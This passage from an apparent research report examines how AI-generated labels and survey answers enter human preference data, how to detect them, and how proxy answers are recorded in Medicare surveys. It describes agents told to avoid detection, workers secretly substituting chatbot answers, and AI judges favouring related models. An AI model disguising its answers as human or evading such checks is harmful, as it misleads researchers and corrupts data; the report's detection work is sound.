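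On two public datasets, one about chatbot helpfulness and harmlessness and one about summaries, this approach matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. Models trained on the resulting data did better than models trained on the fully human-labelled datasets.

The method is good at finding AI labels that conflict with the judge's other labels, but less suited to finding a bias that runs through all of them. If a judge always rates confident answers higher, the reward model learns to do the same, and the two will agree. Xu and colleagues guard against a serious mismatch by asking people about a small sample of the most trusted labels, less than 0.1% of the data. This check would probably reveal a judge that got the task wrong, but not one with a slight bias toward confident answers.

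### People who work with AI tools

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of producing labels for a reward model. They started with a model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks and measured how much each kind of labelling improved it.

| Who checked the labels | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| AI models alone | +0.1 |
| People who saw only the conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
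| People who also saw AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | +1.1 |
| People who followed the full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | +3.2 |

The labels in the last two rows, which people gave with AI assistance, were the most useful. The full procedure required people to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. Liu and colleagues banned them from relying entirely on AI and held them responsible for the final choice.

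The table doesn't show that people without tools are much better than AI. The same people did all three kinds of human labelling, but on a different set of pairs each time. The sets could differ by up to 0.6 points, more than the 0.4 points that people added without tools. The figure for AI alone comes from a separate comparison. Showing the models similar examples that people had already labelled improved the AI labels, adding 0.9 points over AI alone.

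Many of the benchmark questions have checkable answers, such as whether code runs or a claim is true. Tools help with these questions because they provide new information. They are less likely to help someone decide which of two condolence messages is kinder. A chatbot can offer an opinion, but it can't look up what the person prefers.

A high AI share therefore doesn't necessarily mean the data is bad. A rater who uses AI to check a date and then makes up her own mind probably improves the dataset, while one who copies the chatbot's verdict adds the chatbot's preferences to it. The label "AI used" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

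### How stable are the human labels?

The case for AI labels is stronger if human labels are already poor. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many of them are. People often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of such pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the figure was 36%, but the two requests in a pair were less alike. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated two similar requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0.

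Ghafouri and colleagues found that these errors were skewed in one direction, whereas random errors would mostly weaken the signal. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed whether the majority judged a request harmful in 18.6% of cases.

This doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues also say it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent raters improves the reward model. Many labels are easier to give than these because one answer is plainly better.

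Unstable human labels make a "human" dataset less impressive, but they also make AI tastes more influential. When people have no real preference between two answers, their choices tend to cancel out unless something else, such as the wording, pushes them all one way. An AI judge will often choose the same kind of answer every time, so its choices don't cancel out. This is why a small AI share had a large effect in the earlier example about length, where people were indifferent.

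### What average agreement hides

AI judges can agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other, as they did in Jin's study. This agreement, their low cost, and the results of training on AI labels make a strong case for using AI judges.

High average agreement between an AI judge and people can hide how the judge labels pairs that divide people. Suppose 80 of 100 pairs are easy, with 95% of people choosing the same answer, and 20 are contested, with people split 55 to 45. An AI judge that always picks the majority's answer will match a random person 87% of the time, while two random people will match each other 82.5% of the time. The judge scores higher than a person even though its labels show none of the disagreement on the contested pairs.

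If this judge supplies 10% of the labels, the majority's answer wins 59.5% of the comparisons on contested pairs instead of 55%. The score gap nearly doubles, from 0.20 to 0.38. With β at 0.1, the trained model would give the majority's answer 98% of the time instead of 88%. Training on human labels alone already exaggerates a narrow majority, and AI labels make that problem worse.

On MT-Bench, the best judges tested by Norman and colleagues matched human choices about 85% of the time, but this figure excludes the difficult cases in which people had no preference. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.5. With just two equally common answers to choose between, 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.7. Ties probably account for much of the difference, since judges and people often disagree about which pairs are too close to call.

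In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 students labelled 720 pairs of chatbot answers, with two students labelling each pair. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.43 between the students and above 0.8 between most pairs of AI models. The answers that divided the models almost never divided the students, with an overlap below 0.07 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

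A developer who used disagreement between these models to find the questions that divide people would therefore have picked the wrong questions. However, the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and the researchers inferred each model's preferences from how predictable each answer was to the model. Human disagreement was also not very stable. When the same students rated the answers one at a time instead of choosing between two, the overlap with their earlier disagreements was only 0.25.

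### When each model labels data for the next

AI tastes can build up if each new model helps to label the data for its successor. The formula for the trained model gives a rough idea of when this happens. Suppose again that people are indifferent to length, and measure a judge's taste by the score gap that would produce its choices. If its taste is b and it supplies a share ε of the labels, the reward model learns a gap of about εb. Training then divides this by β, so

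taste of the new model ≈ (ε / β) × taste of the old one

If the new model rates answers by the same taste that shapes its own, this repeats with every generation. With β at 0.1 and an AI share of 1%, the taste shrinks to a tenth each time and soon disappears. With a 10% share it stays about the same, which is why the model in the earlier table gave the longer answer nearly as often as the AI raters chose it. With a 20% share it doubles each time until something else limits it.

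This assumes that each generation starts from a model without the taste. If developers instead continue training the previous model, the new taste adds to the old one:

taste of the new model ≈ (1 + ε / β) × taste of the old one

Now even an AI share of 1% makes the taste grow by 10% per generation, so it doubles in about seven generations. Real people would limit this growth, because they are not indifferent to ever-longer answers. Developers can also measure length and correct it. The calculation is more worrying for tastes that nobody measures, such as a liking for certain arguments or a particular tone.

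None of the experiments described here follows a taste through several generations. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* comes closest to testing a single generation. Its model learned from its own judgments, and people thought it had improved. This doesn't show that ten generations would be safe, because the formula predicts that a taste starts small.

Testing a model with a related model could also hide the problem. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that AI judges favour models trained on text written by the judge itself, by a model the judge descends from, or by another model in the same family. It also reports that this bias is harder to detect than previously known ones. If a company uses one family of models to write training data, label it and test the result, its scores could therefore rise partly because the new model resembles the judge.

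### Labels that nobody declares as AI

None of the experiments described here trained a model on undisclosed AI answers from real raters and measured how its behaviour changed. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) covers paid workers who secretly use AI, including for preference labels, but its experiments simulate these workers to test a method for identifying them. This report therefore infers the effect of undisclosed answers on a trained model from declared AI feedback.

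It is reasonable to apply findings about declared AI labels to undeclared ones, because identical labels have the same effect on a reward model either way. But the undeclared labels may be worse. Researchers choose a capable judge, write careful instructions and shuffle the answers, while a rater in a hurry may use a free chatbot and ask only which answer is better.

Undisclosed AI labels may also be concentrated among the most difficult comparisons. Xu and colleagues send difficult comparisons to people and easy ones to AI. A paid rater has a reason to use AI for the difficult ones instead, since long and difficult comparisons take the most time. AI might then supply 1% of all labels but a much larger share of those for which the developer most needs human judgement.

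AI labels passed off as human also weaken the methods that correct for AI bias. In the earlier example, a developer used human labels to find that an AI judge favoured longer answers by 20 points. If 10% of those labels had actually come from the same judge, people would appear to choose the longer answer 52% of the time instead of 50%. The developer would measure a gap of 18 points instead of 20, so the corrected result would also be 52%. Collecting more labels from the same source would not remove this two-point error.

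## Can AI-supplied answers be found and removed?

Detection methods work fairly well on answers that a chatbot has written from scratch, but poorly on those from an agent imitating a particular person. AI-supplied ratings are harder still to detect because they have no wording to analyse. Every method also flags some real people's answers, and a researcher can end up removing more of these than AI answers.

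### Wording

*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tests six existing text detectors on ASURRE, a benchmark that adds three types of AI answers to the original answers from three surveys. The surveys asked about doctoral study, researchers' use of social media, and mental health in the tech industry. All three predate 2020, so people must have written the original answers.

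The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen AI respondent as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| What the AI did | Best text detector on each survey |
|---|---|
| Wrote answers from the questions alone | 0.81 to 0.93 |
| Polished answers that a person had written | 0.64 to 0.74 |
| Answered the whole survey as a particular person | 0.59 to 0.61 |

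These figures come from whichever detector turned out to be best, so someone who had to choose one in advance would usually do worse. One detector scored only 0.28 in a test on the doctoral survey, which means it usually rated the people as more machine-like than the agent.

Text detectors need long passages, but survey answers are short. In the social media survey, the typical respondent wrote nine words in total. The low score for polished answers matters less than the score for agents' answers, because a polished answer still contains the person's own opinion.

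Human readers may do better than software for now. In Xu and Malkin's study of a drone survey, two raters judged which participants had used AI and agreed with each other fairly well. Of the participants they suspected, 80% also looked suspicious in the record of how they had entered their answers.

### How people enter their answers

Xu and Malkin recorded respondents' typing, copying, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They flagged people who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, people who pasted something for every open question, and people who admitted using AI. A looser rule would have flagged too many people, since 31% of respondents copied or pasted something at least once.

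Nobody knows how many of the flags were right, because the researchers had no independent record of who had used AI. An earlier experiment gives some support for treating copying as a sign of AI use. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), workers on Prolific summarised medical abstracts, and a text detector classified the summaries without using the copying records. It labelled as AI-written 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied text and 9% of the rest.

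Other records were less useful. Frequent tab switching matched Xu and Malkin's flags for 80% of respondents, but a rule that flagged nobody would have matched 77%, because only 46 of the 199 respondents were under suspicion. Suspected AI users clicked the mouse about as often as other people. They also took longer, with a median of ten minutes against six, although this difference could be due to chance. A check for people who finish too fast would therefore miss many of them.

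Only 67% of suspected AI users correctly answered a multiple-choice question that tested whether they had understood the survey, compared with 91% of the others, even though leading chatbots get it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people let a chatbot write the text and then click carelessly through the rest. If so, a submission with AI-written comments may contain ratings that the person chose, and removing it because of its comments is not evidence of how good or bad AI ratings are.

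### Patterns across a whole survey

An agent's answers can look human individually but be too regular as a set. In ASURRE's mental health survey, the agent typically answered ten open questions, while people typically answered two. In the doctoral survey, the agent's answers varied in length about half as much as people's, relative to average length.

Wang and colleagues combined four such cues: the length of the shortest answer, the variation in length, the number of questions answered, and how closely each answer's meaning matched its question. Their method needs five responses that definitely came from people. For each cue, it measures how far a respondent is from the median of those five in the direction typical of AI, relative to the usual spread among the five. The respondent's score is the largest of the four results.

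The combined cues had an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.61 for the best text detectors. The cues' average fell from 0.82 for an ordinary agent to 0.66 for the one that Wang and colleagues had worked hardest to make lifelike.

Even an AUROC of 0.75 is too low for a researcher to delete answers automatically. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of people, the combined cues caught 28% of the AI respondents and the text detectors caught 12%. The cues also require several written answers per person. When the researchers removed half of the open questions, the AUROC dropped to 0.66. A feedback form with one comment box would provide very little data for the method.

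### Attention checks and trap questions

Attention checks are poorly suited to catching AI. Westwood's agent passed nearly all of them. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran agents through a test survey 600 times, using three open-weight models small enough to fit on a single computer (seven or eight billion parameters). In the runs that reached the end, the agents passed every attention check on the survey's text and image pages. Models this small are far behind the best ones, so the same checks are unlikely to stop a current commercial agent.

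Panda and colleagues then added a defence to the page of image questions. Text-only agents' scores on the page's attention check fell towards 50%, the score expected from guessing. The defence worked less well against agents that could also process images. Only one of the three that the researchers tried could finish the survey, but it still usually passed the check. The defence also removes the image descriptions that blind people's screen readers rely on, so it could exclude some blind respondents.

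Trap questions ask about things that almost nobody has done. The Pew Research Center compared them with two other screening methods in an online survey of 11,114 American adults in November 2024 (Mercer, 2026, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*). One was a commercial service that tests people before the survey starts. The other was a search for each person's name and address in a file of registered voters. Mercer judged each method by the quality of the answers that remained after screening.

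| Screening method | Respondents removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Poor written answers | Average effect of answer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% | 3 points |
| Commercial prescreening | 48% | 2% | 5% | 4 points |
| Voter file | 64% | 12% | about 12% | 9 points |

The last column shows how much more often people chose an answer when it came first. An answer's position should make no difference to somebody who reads the question. Trap questions did about as well as the commercial service while removing far fewer people. But none of the methods eliminated the problem, and Mercer concludes that no single one is reliable.

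The study is mostly about careless and dishonest people. Mercer classified only 1% of written answers as probably AI-generated, though subtler ones may have gone unnoticed. One in ten respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station, a mistake that a capable AI agent is unlikely to make. Trap questions may therefore improve a dataset considerably without reducing the share of answers that come from AI. They could even raise that share by removing careless people and leaving the agents.

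### Ratings and choices

When workers only choose between responses A and B, a researcher can look for AI-supplied answers by comparing workers' choices. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang and colleagues give credit only for agreement that the AI's own answers can't explain, because two workers who copy the same chatbot will agree nearly every time. Their method extends peer prediction, which scores people by how well their answers predict each other's when nobody knows the right answer.

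1. The developer asks an AI model to answer the same questions, or a sample of them.
2. The developer groups the questions by the AI's answer, so that all those where it chose A are together.
3. Within a group, the developer compares a worker's answer with a colleague's answer to the same question. A match earns the worker one point.
4. The developer then compares the worker's answer with the colleague's answer to a different question in the group. A match here costs one point.
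5. The worker's score is the average result over many such comparisons, with each group weighted by how often the AI gave that answer.

The fourth step removes agreement that comes from habit. Two people who nearly always choose A will match often, but they will match just as often on unrelated questions.

Suppose the AI chose A on 100 questions. Most people also prefer A on 60 of them but prefer B on the other 40. A careful worker sides with the majority 90% of the time, so two careful workers match on the same question with probability

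0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Each of them chooses A on 58% of the questions overall (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). On two different questions they therefore match with probability

0.58 × 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.42 ≈ 0.51

Their score is the difference, 0.31. Someone who copies the AI always answers A in this group and so gains nothing from the comparison.

| Worker and colleague | Match on the same question | Match on different questions | Score |
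|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 82% | 51% | 0.31 |
| One copies the AI, one is careful | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Both copy the AI | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One clicks at random, one is careful | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Real AI models don't give the same answers every time, so copiers won't score exactly zero. How well the method works depends on how much the copied answers still have in common after the developer accounts for its own AI's answers.

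Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. The stronger one covers any kind of cheating, including by a careful cheater who forms a real opinion and then blends it with a chatbot's. It assumes that, once the developer knows its own AI's answer, a cheater's AI answer gives almost no further information about the true answer or about other cheaters' AI answers. This assumption failed in tests with five models. Some correlation remained even when the developer and the cheater used the same model, so the method has no proven protection against careful cheating.

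The weaker guarantee covers people who answer some questions honestly and copy an AI or click at random on the rest. It requires only that people's answers have more in common with each other than AI answers have with people's or with one another, again after allowing for the developer's AI. This was generally true when the developer used the same model as the cheaters. A developer who doesn't know which model they used can calculate the score with several and keep the lowest.

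To test the method, Zhang and colleagues took 10,461 human comparisons of chatbot answers and replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. The method separated workers from cheaters with an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the best older methods. It was also more dependable, scoring below 0.77 in only one trial in ten, while the best older method scored below 0.45 (worse than guessing) equally often.

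The older methods worked well when few workers copied an AI, because a rare copier stands out. The new method's advantage may therefore be small on platforms where only about 1% of submissions involve AI. The new method also requires several people to judge the same pairs and each person to judge many. A data vendor can arrange that, but a chat application can't, because each user is usually the only person who rates the answers to their question.

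### Comparisons inside a product

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a method for the side-by-side comparisons that chat applications sometimes offer. They have a strong model write one answer and a weaker model write the other. Someone who reads both should usually choose the strong model's answer, while someone who clicks at random will choose it half the time. If μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the strong model and η is a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, then

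P(user chooses the strong model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

For one pair of models that Cai and Li tested, μ was 0.74. A user who chooses the strong model in that pair 62% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5. After 50 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.29, so the user could easily be fairly careless or quite attentive. Cai and Li improve the estimate by also estimating how attentiveness varies across all users.

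They tested the method on 400 simulated users who each made 50 choices, then trained a model on the choices of the 80% who seemed most attentive. In one test, the trained model beat the original in 67% of comparisons with filtering, up from 63% without it. In three similar tests, filtering added between 1 and 6 percentage points. When both answers came from the same model, the filter made no difference, because attentive and careless users looked alike.

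The method can remove random clickers, but it could also raise the share of AI raters among the users who remain. An agent that reads both answers will probably choose the strong model's answer at least as often as a person does, so it will look very attentive. In Cai and Li's tests, the ideal user was an AI reward model. If 1% of users let an agent choose, and the filter drops 20% of all users but none of the ones using agents, the AI share rises to 1.25%. The filter would also drop people who prefer the weaker model's style.

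### Identity checks

Identity checks can stop one person from running fifty accounts, but they can't stop a real account holder from using an agent. Accounts with related internet addresses may have the same operator. In Xu and Malkin's study, 41% of the participants in the ordinary MTurk survey had closely related addresses, and none of those on Prolific did. But people with related addresses may just share an office or a network.

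Matching respondents to a voter file was the worst of the three methods in Mercer's study because good respondents often didn't want to give their details. About half of the sample declined to provide a name and address. Only 3% of those who declined said yes to at least ten questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Matching also failed for people who weren't registered to vote. The method kept 36% of the sample, and that group's answers were worse than the full sample's.

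### Asking people not to use AI

Preventing AI use avoids the need to identify which answers came from AI. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of their summary task. Some versions asked workers, directly or indirectly, not to use a language model, and some made AI harder to use. The table shows a text detector's estimates of the share of summaries written by AI.

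| Request | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

In one experiment, directly asking people not to use AI and also putting an obstacle in their way cut estimated AI use by a little over 40%, more than either did alone. Hinting, by asking for the best "human generated" responses, had no clear effect. The experiment is too old for its percentages to describe current behaviour, but people probably still respond to clear rules and extra effort in much the same way.

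Preventing AI use had drawbacks, even when people complied. Among summaries that the detector judged to be human, those by workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. Disabling pasting also removes one of researchers' best signs of AI use.

More recent results are less clear. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to complete the drone survey without AI, their rule flagged none, compared with 8% in the ordinary version. That difference of four people could be due to chance. On MTurk, they disabled copying and pasting, and they estimate that at least 27% of participants may still have used AI. The estimate for the ordinary survey was 84%, but they had to use a different method to calculate it. With copying and pasting disabled, however, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Xu and Malkin recommend asking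 people not to use AI but leaving copying and pasting enabled.

### Agents that decline or identify themselves

Commercial agents often follow a survey's rules better than people do. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three browser agents each attempt their survey 90 times. The table shows how many attempts ended with a completed survey.

| Version of the survey | Claude | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
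| Ordinary | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Asked participants not to use AI | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Copying and pasting disabled | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Gemini declined every time, saying that the consent form called for authentic human answers. Claude declined whenever the survey ruled out AI. Telling the agents to avoid detection made them less likely to finish. This instruction reduced Perplexity's completions from ten out of ten to two out of ten on the ordinary survey.

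The survey also asked participants whether they had used AI. The agents said they had in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed, although they twice named the wrong model. People are less forthcoming; in Veselovsky's experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it. Asking about AI use is therefore an easy way to find ordinary agents, but it misses many people who consult a chatbot.

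This honesty depends on decisions by the companies that make the agents, and a new version could behave differently. Xu and Malkin tested only three products, using an academic survey whose consent form made clear that the researchers wanted people's own answers. Company feedback forms rarely include such a statement, so agents may fill them in more readily. A company that wants to keep agents out should say so on the form.

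### When most flagged answers are human

When AI answers are rare, even a detector with a low error rate can be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose a company collects 10,000 answers, 100 of them from AI, and its detector catches 95 of those 100. In the seven-platform study, 2.4% of people failed at least one of the five best tests under supervision. If the detector wrongly flags the same share of the 9,900 human answers, it will flag about 238 of them, more than twice the number of AI answers it catches.

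- Of the 100 AI answers, it flags 95.
- Of the 9,900 human answers, it flags about 238.

People therefore gave 238 of the 333 flagged answers, or 71%. The same detector is much more trustworthy where AI is common.

| AI share | AI answers flagged | Human answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 238 | 71% |
| 5% | 475 | 228 | 32% |
| 10% | 950 | 216 | 19% |
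| 40% | 3,800 | 144 | 4% |

The combined cues in ASURRE give a worse result when 1% of respondents are AI. Among 10,000 respondents, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of people would flag 28 of the 100 AI respondents and 495 people, so 95% of the flags would be wrong. A stricter threshold that wrongly flags 1% of people would flag 16 AI respondents and 99 people.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the company in the example removed only answers that two such detectors both flagged. If the detectors' errors were independent, it would remove 90 AI answers and about six human ones. In practice, the errors will often be related. For example, someone who writes answers in a separate document and pastes them in may trigger several tests at once.

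Removing all the flagged answers can still make sense despite the false alarms. In the example, it reduces the AI share from 1% to about 0.05% and removes only 2.4% of the human answers. Whether the average becomes more accurate depends on which people are removed. If f is the share of people wrongly removed and D is the average gap between their answers and those of the people who remain, removing them shifts the human average by fD. The error from AI answers has the same form, εΔ. With f at 2.4% and ε at 1%, screening can make the average less accurate once D exceeds about 40% of Δ.

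### Who gets removed by mistake

Earlier research has found that text detectors can be biased against people who write in a second language. The combined cues in ASURRE did not show this bias. In the largest survey, they flagged non-native speakers less often than native speakers, whose answers were longer and closer to the questions.

In Mercer's study, trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than white people. Mercer attributes this mainly to dishonest respondents who falsely claim to be Hispanic, perhaps to qualify for more surveys. That is plausible, but the flags alone don't distinguish a false claim from a real person's mistake. Of the people removed using trap questions, 57% had given a poor written answer or said yes to at least ten questions, compared with 11% of those removed using the voter file.

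Removing bad answers can also make an estimate worse by exposing another error. Before screening, Mercer's sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied in the 2024 election, which Trump had won by about two points. After screening, Harris led by three to seven points, depending on the method. Bogus respondents, who disproportionately claimed to have voted for Trump, had hidden the sample's excess of Harris supporters.

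In preference data, people with unusual tastes are at particular risk of being wrongly removed. Suppose a careful worker in the earlier peer prediction example reliably prefers what most people dislike. She matches a typical colleague on 18% of questions and would match on 49% of unrelated ones, so her score is −0.31, while someone who copies a chatbot scores about zero. A person whose honest choices happen to match the AI's would also score about zero. Removing people with low scores would therefore make people's preferences look more alike than they are.

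A worker who is wrongly flagged can also lose their pay or their account. Wang and colleagues advise against excluding anyone or refusing payment because of a score alone. They recommend having a person review flagged responses and checking whether some groups are flagged more often than others. A reviewer can learn little from a single click on A or B, however, because it has no text to examine. For such ratings, a data vendor could ask flagged workers to judge a few more pairs under supervision and explain their choices.

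## How should answers given on someone's behalf be recorded and used?

Survey organisations that accept proxies can ask who answered. Medicare's survey of its health plan members asks whether anyone helped them answer, and how. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, distinguishes proxies who answered for the member from people who helped in other ways, such as reading the questions aloud. It adjusts each plan's published scores for both kinds of help.

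### How Medicare adjusts a plan's score

The adjustment has three steps.

1. CMS compares the answers of members who had help with those of otherwise similar members who didn't, allowing for differences such as age, education, health and income. The result is a coefficient, the average number of points by which the two groups' answers differ.
2. For each plan, it works out how far the share of respondents who had that kind of help is from the average.
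3. It multiplies the two numbers and subtracts the result from the plan's score.

CMS's *2026 Star Ratings Technical Notes* give a coefficient of −0.0834, on the 0-to-10 overall rating of a health plan, for members who had help with the survey but answered for themselves. If 30% of a plan's respondents had such help, compared with an average of 10%, the extra 20 percentage points lower the plan's score by 0.20 × 0.0834, or about 0.017 points, and CMS adds that amount back. This is 0.17 points on the 0-to-100 scale used for publication. The boundaries between star ratings can be only one point apart, so an adjustment of this size will occasionally change a plan's stars.

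| Rating from 0 to 10 | Someone helped in another way | A proxy answered |
|---|---|---|
| Health plan | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Quality of health care | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Drug coverage, as part of a health plan | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Drug coverage, as a separate plan | +0.06 | +0.41 |

Proxies gave higher answers than similar members on 11 of the 14 questions used to score health plans, while members who had other help gave lower answers on 10. A single "had help" box would combine the two groups and could hide both differences. However, many of the differences are tiny, and CMS gives no margins of error for them.

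Recording help separately also lets users of the data make different choices. NCQA, a non-profit that publishes its own health plan ratings, uses the same Medicare survey without adjusting for the mix of respondents, according to its *HPR Medicare CAHPS Guidance* (2026).

### Medicare's hospital survey now accepts proxies

CMS used to let only the patient answer Medicare's survey about hospital stays. For patients discharged from January 2025, it also allows a proxy to answer, though it still encourages patients to respond themselves (*Summary of Changes to Survey Administration for the HCAHPS 2.0 Survey*, 2023). On the telephone, a proxy can take over if the patient asks for one or if the interviewer notices the patient struggling and offers one. Under CMS's *HCAHPS Survey Instrument (Telephone Script)*, the interviewer also needs the patient's permission.

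CMS's *Addendum to the HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2026) waives the permission requirement for proxies who say they are the patient's legal guardian or conservator, as CMS already did for those with power of attorney. It also lets the interviewer continue with the proxy from the last question the patient answered. One form can therefore contain answers from two people, so recording who answered each question is more accurate than recording one respondent for the whole form.

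CMS adjusts hospital scores as well, but not for proxies. The formula in CMS's *Patient-mix Coefficients for October 2026* (2026) is

y′ = y + a₁(h₁ − m₁) + a₂(h₂ − m₂) + … + a₂₁(h₂₁ − m₂₁)

where y is the hospital's score before this adjustment, h is the hospital's average on some patient characteristic, m is the national average, and a is the correction for that characteristic. For example, patients who planned their stay in advance are 7.18 percentage points more likely to give the hospital a top rating, so a is −7.18 points. If 40% of a hospital's patients planned their stay, compared with 20.35% nationally, its score falls by 7.18 × 0.1965, or about 1.4 points. CMS introduced this term in January 2025, when it began to accept proxies, but none of the 21 terms covers proxies themselves.

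PRC describes a 2021 experiment in which allowing proxies had no effect on hospital scores. That is a reasonable argument for leaving them out, but if few people used a proxy, even a substantial bias would have been hard to see. Suppose proxies give 3% of the answers and are 5 percentage points less likely to give a top rating. The average score would fall by 0.15 points, too little to notice, but a hospital where proxies give 20% of the answers would lose 1 point.

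### Whose view should the proxy give?

Survey designers can ask proxies to answer as they think the patient would (the proxy–patient instruction) or to give the proxies' own view of the patient (the proxy–proxy instruction). Under the first instruction, a daughter might estimate what her father would say about his pain, while under the second she would say how much pain she thinks he is in.

*Proxy reporting in health* (Dagne, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies that reported which instruction family carers had received. Eight used both instructions, and four used only the proxy–patient one. The same instruction could be worded very differently, and one version told carers to forget themselves.

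Proxies can be asked to answer as the patient would or to give their own view, but neither instruction consistently brings their answers closer to the patient's. In an orthopaedic clinic, agreement was substantial when proxies answered as the patient and moderate when they gave their own view. In a study of cancer patients, proxies' own views were closer to the patients' answers on questions about daily functioning. According to Dagne and colleagues, it is also unknown whether proxies consistently follow the instruction they get. A proxy who starts from her own view may give much the same answer under either instruction.

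An AI agent's answer is a different kind of data depending on whether the agent was asked to predict a person's answer or to give its own. If it is asked "What rating would this employee give the help desk?", it gives a delegated answer, which a researcher can check against the employee's own. If it is asked "How well did the help desk handle this ticket?", it gives its own judgement. When an agent uses its own judgement to choose between two chatbot replies for a programmer, the choice is AI feedback and doesn't belong in human preference data, however sensible it is.

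Caiels, Rand and colleagues (2019) interviewed 43 British carers for *Exploring the views of being a proxy*. The carers suggested that a proxy form should have room for both the proxy's own answer and the answer the proxy thinks the person would give. An agent could easily give both. If its own rating and its prediction of the user's rating are almost always the same, it is probably not using much information about the user.

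The paid carers also wanted a box for comments, partly because they feared that a low score would reflect badly on them. A company has a similar conflict of interest when its agent rates the company's own service, so the record should also show who supplied the agent.

### What the task force recommends

A task force on proxies for adults, set up by the International Society for Quality of Life Research, examined 39 guidelines, questionnaires and other documents (Lapin, Cohen and colleagues, 2023, *Development of consensus-based considerations for use of adult proxy reporting*). Only 12 included guidance on whose view the proxy should give, and eight didn't mention proxies.

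Under their checklist, researchers should decide in advance when they will accept a proxy and who may act as one. They should tell proxies whose view to give and which subjects they may report on, and use the same proxy throughout a study. In the analysis, they should consider adjusting for proxy answers and check whether the conclusions change without them. Published results should distinguish proxies' answers from patients' own.

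Lapin and colleagues also note that when patients can't report for themselves, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends using observers instead of proxies. An observer reports only what anyone could see, such as behaviour that suggests pain, and doesn't estimate how bad the pain feels. An agent could likewise report that the user tried three times, gave up after eleven minutes and asked for a refund, and leave the satisfaction score blank. The company would get fewer ratings, but it wouldn't mistake the agent's guesses for the user's opinions.

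### A record for AI answers

Four pieces of information would cover most of what later users of the data need to know. The middle column shows how the record might look for a help desk survey.

| What to record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered each question | An AI agent, with the model, version and supplier | Different models can make different errors |
| What the agent knew | The ticket and closing notes, but nothing the employee had said about them | It shows whether the rating could reflect the employee's view |
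| Which instruction it had | Predict the employee's rating | It separates delegated answers from the agent's own judgement |
| Whether the person reviewed the result | Opened the draft and changed one answer of four | It separates considered approval from an unread click |

The record should keep both the agent's draft and the final answer. If employees who change their drafts usually lower the score, the drafts are probably too generous. These edits are weaker evidence than answers from a random sample of employees, because people who edit a draft may also be the most dissatisfied.

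Software can collect much of this automatically. ServiceNow's system writes the drafts and sends the link for accepting them, so it should be able to record the model, the information supplied and whether the person used the draft. A survey platform can't record these details when someone consults a chatbot in another window, so it has to ask the respondent for them.

Existing products and practices cover only parts of such a record. ServiceNow lets people review a draft. Prolific offers researchers checks that flag suspected AI use, but a flag doesn't show what information the AI had or whose view it gave. The commercial agents that Xu and Malkin tested nearly always disclosed AI use when the survey included a question about it, but the AI Agent Index found that Browser Use doesn't identify itself to websites. Some researchers in Velutharambath's survey kept AI answers without labelling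 them.

### Correcting AI answers with a sample of people's own

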